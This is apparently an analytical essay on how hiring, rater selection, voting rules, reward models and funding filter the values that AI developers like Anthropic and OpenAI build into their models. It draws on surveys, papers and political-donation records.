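Someone with access to Anthropic's records could test the effect of the stock question by comparing people hired before it appeared with people hired after. Anthropic has had a culture interview "since day one", according to its president, Daniela Amodei. But two former employees told Axios that the stock question was not part of it when they knew the process, and posts on Blind suggest that some candidates heard it in 2025. The comparison would be weak because the company's value rose over the same period, which probably attracted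 different applicants.

Comparing the values of recruits passed by strict and lenient interviewers would be a better test. If Anthropic assigns candidates to interviewers more or less at random, both kinds of interviewer see the same mix of people, so any difference between the two groups of recruits must come from the interview. Economists have studied courts this way, by comparing defendants who happened to get a harsh judge with those who got a mild one. Anthropic would only need to record who interviewed whom and survey recruits on their first day.

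Axios's reporting is good evidence that Anthropic tries to select for one value. It doesn't show how often candidates fail the interview, or that the interview favours any political view or wider moral outlook.

### What happens after people join

Fortune reported that Dario Amodei says he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure Anthropic's culture is good. That is an attempt at socialisation, but it doesn't prove that the socialisation works. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. The company replied that it remains true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

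A single staff survey can't settle the matter. If it showed that long-serving employees were more committed to safety than new ones, the result would be as ambiguous as Breed's figures on older and younger reporters. Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its employees over four days in August 2026, so it could also survey each year's recruits when they join and again later.

### Whether a developer should screen for values

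The argument for screening is that Anthropic may one day have to choose between safety and a great deal of money. Staff who joined for the shares would have a strong reason to resist a costly pause, and a company full of them might not be able to carry one out. Axios mentions two decisions in which Anthropic seemed to put its mission first. It refused a deal that would have given the US military unrestricted use of its technology, and it limited access to Mythos, the model with the strongest cyber abilities. But neither decision clearly lost money overall, since the Claude app reached the top of the US app store charts after the military dispute. Both are therefore weak evidence that staff would accept a real loss.

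Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises Anthropic, writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the company has "hired and worked to establish" a relatively strong safety culture, though he thinks that culture is still inadequate.

Screening may keep out the people most likely to notice when the mission goes wrong. The stock question can help separate candidates who want money from those who want safety, but it doesn't bring in people who think Anthropic makes the world less safe, because most of them will never apply. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". If nearly everyone at the company accepts that a careful developer should stay at the frontier, they won't often debate the point in meetings. Some dissenters do get in. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic,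 resigned in September 2026 and accused the company of recklessness.

Both arguments seem right, but for different jobs. Willingness to lose money is almost a qualification for someone who can delay the release of a dangerous model. It is irrelevant to deciding how a model should talk about abortion or immigration, and colleagues who all passed the same interview may share unexamined assumptions about those subjects.

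### What surveys reveal about insiders

The August survey gives the clearest picture of opinion inside a developer. Anthropic asked its staff and American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The odds of expecting this were about 10 to 1 among staff and 0.64 to 1 among the public, a ratio of roughly 16. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used AI that way.

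The survey methods explain little of this large gap. Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, describes them in a Korean summary of the survey report and its appendix. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Half answered about 2027 and half about 2030. Anthropic did not weight its staff's answers, which came from between a quarter and a half of the company, depending on which headcount is right. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Only the public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did on each question. The researchers left those people out of the percentages, so counting them would widen the gap. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults again in September, the public's figure had risen to 44%.

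Sacher and colleagues also found that staff and the public reasoned similarly about jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. According to Park's summary, the researchers suspect that the two groups differ because their experience of what AI can do differs. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less. If experience explains the gap, much of it may have developed after staff joined the company. But people who already expected rapid progress were more likely to apply to an AI company, and nobody surveyed the applicants.

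This gap, however wide, is in forecasts, which are beliefs about what will happen, rather than in values, which are views of what would be good or right. A disagreement is about values if it would remain even after both sides agreed on the facts. An engineer and her neighbour might want the same future and disagree only about how soon AI will win a Nobel Prize. Even so, a forecast can affect a model's behaviour. Someone who expects such abilities by 2030 has more reason to write strict rules about weapons than someone who expects them in 2080.

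Other surveys come closer to measuring values, but they cover AI researchers in general rather than the staff of particular companies. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 American adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked when AI systems might become able to feel and perceive, and what developers and governments should do about it. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), Loakman and Lin asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe, whether companies should be able to train models on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent.

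| Question | Insiders | Public | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 91% yes | 39% yes | Forecast | Sacher and colleagues |
| Will AI be able to do at least 80% of your current job by 2030? | Over half yes | 5% of workers yes | Forecast | Sacher and colleagues |
| How likely are AI systems with subjective experience by 2034? | 25% (median) | 30% (median) | Forecast | Dreksler and colleagues |
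| Should developers never choose to build such systems? | 17% agree | 41% agree | Policy view | Dreksler and colleagues |
| Should governments regulate such systems now? | 41% agree | 66% agree | Policy view | Dreksler and colleagues |
| May companies train on public data without explicit consent? | 31% in favour | 4% in favour | Mostly a value | Loakman and Lin |

Dreksler and colleagues' results are more useful for separating disagreements about values from disagreements about forecasts. Researchers and the public had similar forecasts of when AI might have experiences, but they differed sharply on whether anyone should build such AI. That looks like a difference in values, though some of it may come from different forecasts of danger, since 59% of the public thought such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI, compared with 46% of the researchers. The two groups did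 not differ significantly on whether to protect the welfare of such systems for its own sake, which is close to a pure question of value.

The copyright question matters for training because a developer's staff choose which text the model learns from. Practitioners also have a personal interest in it. Loakman and Lin suggest that they may find permissions burdensome and that faster research may help their careers. The sample is weak, however. The researchers recruited through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site, and only 33 of the 102 practitioners who first responded worked in industry. A gap of 31% to 4% is probably too large to be an accident of recruitment, but the exact figures could easily be wrong for the staff of any one company. Even among the practitioners, 64% opposed training without consent, so companies that do it are not just following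 the profession's majority view.

In 2024 the Pew Research Center ran a larger comparison, surveying more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 US-based experts who had published on AI. Loakman and Lin report that the experts were significantly more optimistic about AI's effects on medical care, education and the economy. In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded with Pew's Eileen Yam in September 2025, the gap is described as "night and day". Optimism depends on people's values as well as their forecasts, because they have to judge whether the effects they expect are good.

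A developer could learn more about its staff's values by asking what they hope for and fear from AI, then comparing their answers with the public's. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and asked them to rank their hopes for AI. Curing diseases was among the top three for 48%, and helping people with disabilities for 36%. Job losses were the most common fear, at 64%. If staff ranked the same lists differently, that would be better evidence of a difference in values than different answers to questions about 2030.

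### What political donations can and can't show

Outsiders can use federal records of political donations to study the staff of several developers at once. In the 2026 elections, employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI gave to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had championed a New York law on AI safety, and to Scott Wiener, who wrote a California AI safety bill that OpenAI's leaders opposed. An observer might conclude that the staff of both companies favour regulation.

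The donors are too few to show what employees in general think. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, totaling more than $880,000 and averaging more than $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. Even if all 70 wanted regulation, that alone would be almost no evidence about the views of the thousands of colleagues who gave nothing. At OpenAI, Transformer counted 162 donations worth more than $300,000 and noted that many of the largest donors seemed to work on AI safety.

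The money is even more concentrated, so donation totals mostly reflect the views of a few wealthy people. Transformer's online tracker lists $5.29 million in AI-related political donations by individuals at Anthropic. Six people, including Dario Amodei, gave at least $4.1 million of that. At Google DeepMind, one engineer gave $250,000 of the roughly $320,000 in donations that Mission Local found.

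Employees' donations are also a poor guide to what a company's leaders want. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave a combined $50 million to two networks of political committees, one backing Donald Trump and the other, Leading the Future, supporting candidates friendly to the AI industry. Leading the Future spent $6 million against Bores through a related committee. But 16 OpenAI employees gave Bores $86,000 directly, and others gave larger sums to committees that supported him, according to Mission Local. At Anthropic, by contrast, Amodei's donations went to the same side as his employees'.

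The records also have smaller faults. They name donors only once their gifts reach $200, and they sometimes list the wrong employer. Transformer found one person who had left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 but whose donations still appeared under OpenAI. Its tracker covers AI-related recipients, so it can't show how staff lean on taxes or abortion. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, some of whose employees gave to the same candidates, but anyone can check its counts against the public filings.

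Donations still give some information about the people who made them, which matters if those people influence training. Jan Leike, one of the six large donors, led Anthropic's Alignment Science team until May 2026. The similarity between donors at the two companies is also slight evidence against the culture interview as an explanation for their views, since OpenAI's staff didn't have to pass it. The donors may have gotten their politics from the AI safety community, which many of them belonged to before either company hired them.

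### How staff views reach the model

The average opinion at a company matters less than the opinions of the people who write its rules. The philosopher Amanda Askell wrote most of Anthropic's constitution, and Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, wrote significant parts of it. The other named authors are Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder with close ties to effective altruism. Carlsmith used to work at Open Philanthropy too. A view common in that circle could therefore enter the constitution even if few other employees shared it.

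Hiring could plausibly shape a model's values through the people who draft its rules, but the drafters' backgrounds don't prove that it did. Drafters can write rules they wouldn't choose themselves. The text is better evidence. An observer can look for passages that take a side on a contested question, then check whether the model follows them. When a company publishes successive versions, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec, an observer can also check whether the wording changed after a drafter arrived. The timing alone wouldn't show whether the new drafter caused the change or a manager ordered it.

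Elon Musk has described a route that would involve far more employees. In August 2026 he told staff at SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI company xAI, that the company would train its Grok model on internal data. "In a way, it will be trained on you," he said, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026). He told them to think of themselves as the model's parents and said it would inherit their thoughts, ideas and beliefs. If the plan works as he described, SpaceX's past hiring decisions will filter Grok's values, even though the company made most of them to build rockets. Musk is also directing those values, since he chose this workforce as a source because he wanted its values in the model.

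How much Grok would inherit depends on details SpaceX hasn't given, including which messages and records it will use. Engineers' messages about valves contain few opinions on immigration, so they may barely change the model's stances. The mathematics experiment by Liu and colleagues is a reason for caution, but in it leanings passed from one model to another, so it doesn't show that an engineer's working notes would have the same effect.

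Meta began a similar programme in April 2026 and paused it in June, after private conversations and performance data became visible across the company. Much of the industry's interest in such data comes from wanting to build agents that can use office software, and a record of mouse clicks probably reflects less of a person's values than a record of arguments. Letting employees opt out adds another filter, because those who object will be missing from the data.

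Staff also influence a model through the instructions they write for raters. Suppose they tell raters that a good answer on abortion presents both sides. A rater with strong views either way should then prefer the balanced answer, and the few employees who wrote that instruction will have had more effect than thousands of raters. If they ask only for "helpful" and "respectful" answers, each rater has to decide what those words mean, and it matters much more who the raters are.

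## Checking the rater filter

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each described the people who rated answers for their early models, and they had chosen them in nearly opposite ways. OpenAI wrote detailed instructions and hired people partly because they agreed with its researchers. Anthropic mostly let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and didn't screen them for agreement. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups among the OpenAI raters who answered its survey. Anthropic's raters all lived in the United States and 68% of them were White, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of what AI developers disclose.

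Any of several steps can filter the values behind the ratings that reach a reward model. A rater has to sign up with a contractor, live in the right country, read the right language, pass a test, follow instructions and keep the job. The developer then decides what to do when two raters disagree.

### OpenAI's forty contractors

The fullest public account of how a developer chose its raters is still *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI, which supplies training data. It kept the team small to stay in close touch with it. At least 96% of the material was in English, so the job suited people who read English well, wherever they lived.

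Candidates took a four-part test. They flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers to customers' prompts, and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers measured how often each candidate's flags and rankings agreed with their own, and graded the written replies out of 7. In the fourth part, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech about. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that could cover many groups but couldn't legally hire by demographic category. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, though the researchers made the final choice by judgement.

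A test like this selects for agreement with the researchers. It may also select for particular politics, depending on how many of its questions depend on values. Some of them probably did, because OpenAI counted a passage as sensitive if it could arouse strong negative feelings, including by being political or judgemental.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and careful candidates match the researchers on 85% of them. One candidate is just as careful but holds the opposite view on a contested subject, so she matches them on only 15% of the questions about it. If there are 20 such questions, she scores 71 and falls below the cutoff. If there are 5, she scores between 81 and 82 and passes. A developer could check whether it is rejecting candidates for their views by looking at which questions they answered differently from the researchers.

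OpenAI sent its raters an anonymous survey, and 19 of them replied:

| Characteristic | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%, seven others 5% each |
| Ethnicity (some gave more than one) | Southeast Asian 53%, White 32%, Latinx 16%, Black 11%, East Asian 5% |
| Gender | Male 50%, female 44%, nonbinary or other 6% |
| Age | 18–24: 26%, 25–34: 47%, 35–44: 11%, 45–54: 11%, 55–64: 5% |
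| Highest qualification | High school 11%, undergraduate degree 53%, master's degree 37% |

Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, and about half of the team didn't answer. The table also doesn't cover politics or religion, so it describes the raters' demographics but not their values. Comparing it with an earlier OpenAI project does show how fast a pool can change. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) surveyed 21 raters, who were more likely to be White and American than those in the table.

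Ouyang and colleagues also ran something close to a test of their filter. They hired a second group from the same vendors, gave it no screening test and used none of its ratings for training. This group preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened raters did. The unscreened raters also agreed with one another slightly more often (77%, against 73%). If the screening test had selected an unusually like-minded group, we would expect the screened raters to agree more often.

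This is fairly good evidence that the screening had little effect on which answers won overall. It is much weaker evidence about contested values, because few of the prompts raised any. The raters labelled about 8% of the prompts used to train the reward model as asking for opinionated content, and about 1% as asking for a moral judgement. The prompts were also filtered, because they came from OpenAI's customers, who for most of the project had joined from a waitlist that began with the company's employees and their contacts.

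The researchers also split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72% of the time and the choices of raters in the fifth group 70% of the time. So no group of raters was very different from the rest. But all the raters had come through the same vendors and screening, so the test couldn't detect a bias they all shared.

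### Instructions and dismissals

Raters who pass the test still have to follow the company's instructions. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data, and to reverse that order when they evaluated the finished models. The same rater would have preferred different answers to a dangerous request at each stage. For borderline cases in the evaluations, OpenAI told raters to choose the answer they would rather get from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". That is a reasonable standard for a commercial product, but someone who wanted a frank argument about religion might choose a different answer.

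Instructions can also have unintended effects. InstructGPT sometimes answered simple questions by listing several possibilities when there was one fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, so raters favoured hedged answers and the reward model learned to favour them too. Examining only the raters' backgrounds would have missed this likelier cause.

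The next filter is deciding which raters keep working. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes developers checking raters' agreement with researchers and choosing the best performers as "super raters". These checks catch people who click at random, but they can also remove people who disagree for good reasons. Because the checks are repeated, even a mild bias adds up. Suppose 40% of a pool hold a minority view, and a monthly check keeps 95% of the majority and 85% of the minority. After six checks, the minority makes up about 25% of the remaining raters.

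A threat of dismissal can also change the ratings without changing who the raters are. Someone who needs the money has a reason to choose the answer the checker probably expects, much as the reporters Breed studied learned which stories their editors wanted. To detect this, a developer could have its raters judge the same contested answers twice, once as ordinary work and once in an anonymous survey that can't affect their jobs. If the two sets of ratings differ, some raters are probably hiding their views at work.

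### What happens to a minority's votes

Some developers ask several people to rate each item and keep the majority's choice. This gives a small majority more influence than its numbers would suggest. Suppose 60% of a large pool prefer answer A, and a developer picks three raters at random. A wins if all three prefer it or if exactly two do:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

So a view held by 60% of raters wins 64.8% of the items. The effect grows as the number of raters per item rises, and it is harsher on small minorities:

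| Raters per item | Items won by a view that 60% hold | Items won by a view that 20% hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 3.3% |

A vote among three raters raises the odds of the majority view from 1.5 to 1.84, so it works like a filter that favours that view by about 1.2 to 1. Hiring more raters for each item strengthens the filter, even though it may seem fairer.

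Developers have a good reason to use majority votes, which remove the mistake when one rater misreads a question. But a vote treats a rater who disagrees after careful thought the same as one who clicks carelessly. The InstructGPT team avoided this problem because, to save money, it had only one person judge most of its comparisons. That left the team with little information about which comparisons its raters would have disagreed on.

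Discarding weak preferences can let a minority outvote a majority. Chalkidis reports that Anthropic's raters in 2022 could say how strongly they preferred an answer, and that the company left out comparisons marked with the weakest preference. If 60 raters mildly prefer A, 40 strongly prefer B, and half of the 60 mark the weakest preference, B wins by 40 votes to 30. This may be fair if strong feelings mean that more is at stake, but it also gives more influence to people who feel strongly about everything.

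### Who rates models now

The industry has grown a great deal since OpenAI managed its raters in a single chat room. *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (Oxford Economics, 2025) estimates that data annotation provided income for nearly 200,000 people in the United States in 2024. Only some of these people rate chatbots, because the estimate covers all kinds of labelling, including labelling images for self-driving cars.

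Scale AI sponsored the report's survey of 914 American workers on Outlier, a platform that Scale owns. Oxford Economics emailed a random selection of workers in October 2025, and taking part was voluntary. Of those who answered, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the American workforce, and more than 40% had a master's or doctorate. About 58% were women, around two-thirds were White, and 84% spoke mainly English at home.

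Scale has an interest in showing that its workers are skilled and content, but the education figure is plausible. As models improve, developers need people who can spot a mistake in a legal argument or a medical scan, and the report describes vendors that specialise in each. American graduates differ politically from other Americans, so hiring for degrees can also change the political mix of a pool, even if nobody selects for politics.

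Nearly 70% of the Outlier workers said a passion for the AI industry had drawn them to the job, and half hoped to work in AI or a related field within ten years. Such a pool probably includes few people who think nobody should build AI systems. Their scarcity would matter most when a model has to answer questions about AI itself.

A second survey, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, gives a much bleaker account of the work. It combines a survey of 160 American data workers with 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance. AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, want better conditions for these workers, just as Scale wants a good reputation. The two surveys probably reached different people, and many of Scale's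 respondents had another job.

Working conditions affect how much of a rater's judgement gets into the ratings. In the union's survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Among those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A rushed rater may judge a response by its length or tone without considering the values it expresses. Rushed ratings can therefore weaken the effect of any political lean in the rater pool while adding other biases.

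About three-quarters of these workers were also concerned that AI spreads disinformation, and just over half believed they were training it to replace other people's jobs. So not all raters share the enthusiasm of those on Outlier. But neither survey's published results include the raters' views on abortion, immigration or religion, which an observer would need to predict a model's lean on those subjects.

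Developers could supply this information, but they have published less about their raters as their models have become more widely used. Chalkidis reviewed the documents of six model families up to September 2025. OpenAI gave the details above for InstructGPT but nothing further about its raters for GPT-4 or later models. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said it used several data-work platforms and listed the kinds of task, but did not say who did them. Google said it considered diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but it was unclear whether these included the ratings used for training. The French developer Mistral disclosed so little about this part of its training that Chalkidis left it out of the review.

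The use of outside vendors also makes a lean harder to detect. Oxford Economics names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the main customers for generative AI work, and only a handful of vendors work closely with the leading developers. If rivals draw on the same workers, their models may share a lean that comparing them can't reveal, as with Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspapers.

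### How much a different pool changes a model

A lopsided rater pool affects a model's values only if the raters' lean survives training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* by training the same models on ratings from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a site that finds research participants. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts were all about gender. The answers came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to write as a Republican voter or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

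The groups judged the answers differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For example, if half of the women called an answer toxic, about 45% of the men would. The odds of rating an answer as more emotionally aware were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black participants than for White participants.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned seven models with direct preference optimisation, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They also varied how they combined the ratings and how finely raters could express themselves. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results:

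| Comparison | Quality measured | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal raters, compared with conservative | Emotional awareness | 4.9 higher |
| White raters, compared with Black | Emotional awareness | 4.6 higher |
| Female raters, compared with male | Toxicity | 3.5 lower |
| Five-point scale, compared with two-point | Toxicity | 4.4 lower |
| All ratings kept, compared with majority vote | Toxicity | 8.4 lower |
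| All ratings kept, compared with unanimous items only | Toxicity | 20.3 lower |

The choice of group therefore changed the models' scores by about 3 to 5 points. The ratings affected only the quality they measured. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings didn't significantly change emotional awareness. The direction of the effect may look odd, since conservative and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the answers. A likely explanation is that training on lenient ratings improves a model less.

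How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used. The rating scale mattered slightly more than the rater's sex for toxicity, and about as much as the rater's politics or ethnicity for emotional awareness. Most of the benefit of keeping every rating probably came from recording how far raters disagreed, though part of it could come from having more data. Averaging the ratings leaves only one score per answer, yet it worked nearly as well as keeping them all and much better than using a single rater's score.

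People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Knowing that a rater is conservative therefore helps fairly little in predicting how they will rate a given answer, and a pool with balanced demographics may still have unbalanced values.

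These figures come from replacing one group entirely with another, which no developer is likely to do by accident. If the effect is proportional, raising a pool's liberal share from 50% to 60% would change emotional awareness by about half a point. Other subjects might produce larger effects, because toxicity and emotional awareness aren't political positions, and prompts about gender may divide people differently from prompts about taxes. The models had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading commercial models. Some groups were also small, such as the 138 Black participants, who could supply at most 690 ratings of any one quality.

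A stronger, more consistent bias can have a much clearer effect. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to preference data and examined how it affected the trained model. They asked models to recommend one of two jobs to a person, where one job was held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, and varied only the person's name and pronouns. They then flipped, with a set probability, each preference label that went against the gender stereotype, and repeated the experiment with increasing probabilities.

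They trained ordinary reward models on these labels, used them to pick the best of several answers, and fine-tuned the main models on the chosen answers. As the share of flipped labels rose, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS recommended more jobs that matched the stereotype. Its film recommendations also became more stereotyped, although the training had included no film recommendations. Results were similar for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Raters' bias can therefore affect a model's answers on subjects they never rated.

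The researchers also tried a different kind of reward model, which could score answers only on a list of behaviours drawn from Anthropic's constitution. One item on the list was treating people differently because of their sex, but no item recorded which sex benefited. This reward model had no direct way to reward the stereotype, so it passed on little of the bias. Two developers with equally biased raters could therefore end up with quite different models if they used different kinds of reward model.

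The bias in this experiment was artificial and always pushed in the same direction. Real raters' biases are weaker and often cancel out, so the result shows that bias can pass from raters into a model, but not how much does so in a commercial model.

### When the rater is a model

Developers increasingly use AI feedback for ratings, which removes some of the filters above, such as vendor recruitment and degree requirements. But with no other raters to offset it, a single model's lean can affect every comparison. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a pool of human raters gives the reward model examples of both preferences. An AI rater that has learned which answer most people prefer might choose A every time, just as a majority vote among thousands of raters would.

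The people who shaped the judging model then matter more than any raters the developer hires afterwards, even when the model is given written rules. Gaebler and colleagues asked three models to rank answers according to Anthropic's constitution, which discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The reward model fitted to Gemma's rankings still rewarded sycophancy, while the one fitted to Qwen's was roughly neutral and the one fitted to GPT-OSS's penalised it. A developer that publishes its rules without naming the model that applied them leaves out a large part of the filter.

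Raters can also use AI without telling anyone. A rater who is short of time and paid little per task can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. The developer then mistakes the choices of another company's model, which reflect that model's leanings, for human judgement.

A fairly small number of raters who secretly use a chatbot can reverse a result. Suppose 60% of honest raters prefer B, but 30% of the pool use a chatbot that always picks A. The share of ratings for A is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, so A wins. A survey of the raters' politics would be misleading here, because the chatbot made some of the judgements.

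Checks on agreement could make this worse. Raters who use the same chatbot will agree with one another unusually often, and if the chatbot is good, they will often agree with the researchers too. A developer that dismisses outliers may therefore keep the raters who secretly use a chatbot and lose some honest ones. A better check would include pairs on which popular chatbots are known to choose the worse answer, and see which raters repeatedly choose it too.

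### When a skewed pool is a fault

OpenAI's raters in 2022 weren't typical of its customers or of humanity. Whether this was a fault depends on what the company wanted them for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, so that their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers disagree.

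| Role of the raters | Whom to hire | When a skewed pool is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who reproduce the designers' answers | When their own views lead them away from those answers |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | When nobody in the pool would notice a certain error or harm |
| Evidence about public opinion | A cross-section of the public, or good judges of its views | When the pool's verdicts differ from the public's |
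| Authority | A random and representative group | Nearly always, because their authority depends on representing the public |

Coyne places InstructGPT mainly in the first row, and OpenAI's researchers said as much in their paper: "we are aligning to our preferences". On this view, the 75% cutoff made sense, and it was not a problem that many raters were young Filipinos and Bangladeshis, as long as they applied the researchers' standards. Anyone who objects to the resulting values should ask who the researchers were and how they were hired.

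Anthropic's 2022 project comes closer to using raters as evidence. The company hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd" and chose raters partly for the sophistication of their conversations. An entirely American pool is a more serious weakness here, because people in one country may not recognise what would insult or endanger people in another. Raters meant to notice harms need a wide range of experience between them, though the pool does not necessarily have to match the population's proportions.

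How to interpret disagreement among raters also depends on their role. InstructGPT's screened raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If their job was to copy the researchers' judgments, much of the remaining 27% was error, and a majority vote would help remove it. If their job was to report public opinion, the disagreement was part of the result, and a majority vote would discard it. If raters have the authority to decide, a majority vote may be a fair way to settle disagreements, but Coyne thinks this needs a moral argument, especially where a minority would lose repeatedly.

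He also argues that some combinations of roles are incoherent. A company can't dismiss raters for disagreeing with its researchers and then say that the public chose the model's values. He warns that such a claim can shift responsibility away from designers who keep most of the control. Chalkidis found that Anthropic described Claude 3 and 3.7 as aligned with "human values", whereas OpenAI's InstructGPT paper referred to the preferences of a specific group of people. The second description makes it easier to see who is responsible for the result.

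Coyne recommends choosing a role for each kind of question instead of one role for the whole process, which is useful for judging the move to specialist raters. A panel of doctors is a good source of evidence on whether a dose is safe, even if their politics are unusual, but it has no special claim to decide how a model should discuss whether assisted dying ought to be legal. If a developer sends both questions to its medical raters because both mention patients, a sensible test of knowledge also ends up filtering whose values shape the model.

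## Checking the funding filter

Computing accounts for far more of the cost of a leading model than raters and researchers do. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it had commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

Funding can filter values in three ways without anyone giving an instruction. Investors decide which developers can afford to train a leading model. To check their influence, an observer needs to know who invested, what voting rights and board seats they got, and ideally which developers investors turned down. Founders may also drop a commitment that puts investors off. Comparing dated versions of a company's policies with the dates of its funding rounds would help to show whether this happened. Customers' spending keeps some products going, and a breakdown of revenue by product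 and type of customer would show which ones. Herman and Chomsky's ownership and advertising filters worked on newspapers in much the same way.

### Who can afford a leading model

Part of the funding filter acts before founders approach investors, because people who think nobody should build more powerful AI don't raise money to build it. The founders of every leading developer therefore believe, at least, that building such systems is better than leaving them to others. Their models may reflect assumptions that follow from this belief.

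Investors sometimes back a company that gives up revenue on principle. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised about $3 billion in 2024 and 2025 for Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. By comparison, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company can raise a few billion dollars while promising to sell nothing, but none has yet raised a hundred billion that way.

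### From safety donors to sovereign funds

Anthropic's first backers cared about the same risks as its founders. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, led a $124 million round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then a leading donor to effective altruism, led a $580 million round in 2022. Even if safety-minded people supplied all the money in both rounds, it would be about 0.5% of the $141 billion. But the early money probably mattered far out of proportion to its share, because it let these founders start a company and choose its first staff.

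After FTX collapsed, its estate sold its stake of roughly 8% in Anthropic. Augment Pulse, an investor newsletter, gives a price of $884 million for the 2024 sale. The largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund in Abu Dhabi. The money went to the FTX estate, not to Anthropic, so the sale is weak evidence that Anthropic depended on Gulf funding.

By then, cloud companies were supplying much larger sums. Before the listing, Google had put in about $23 billion and Amazon about $18 billion, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion more, of which $30 billion depended on milestones, according to Fortune.

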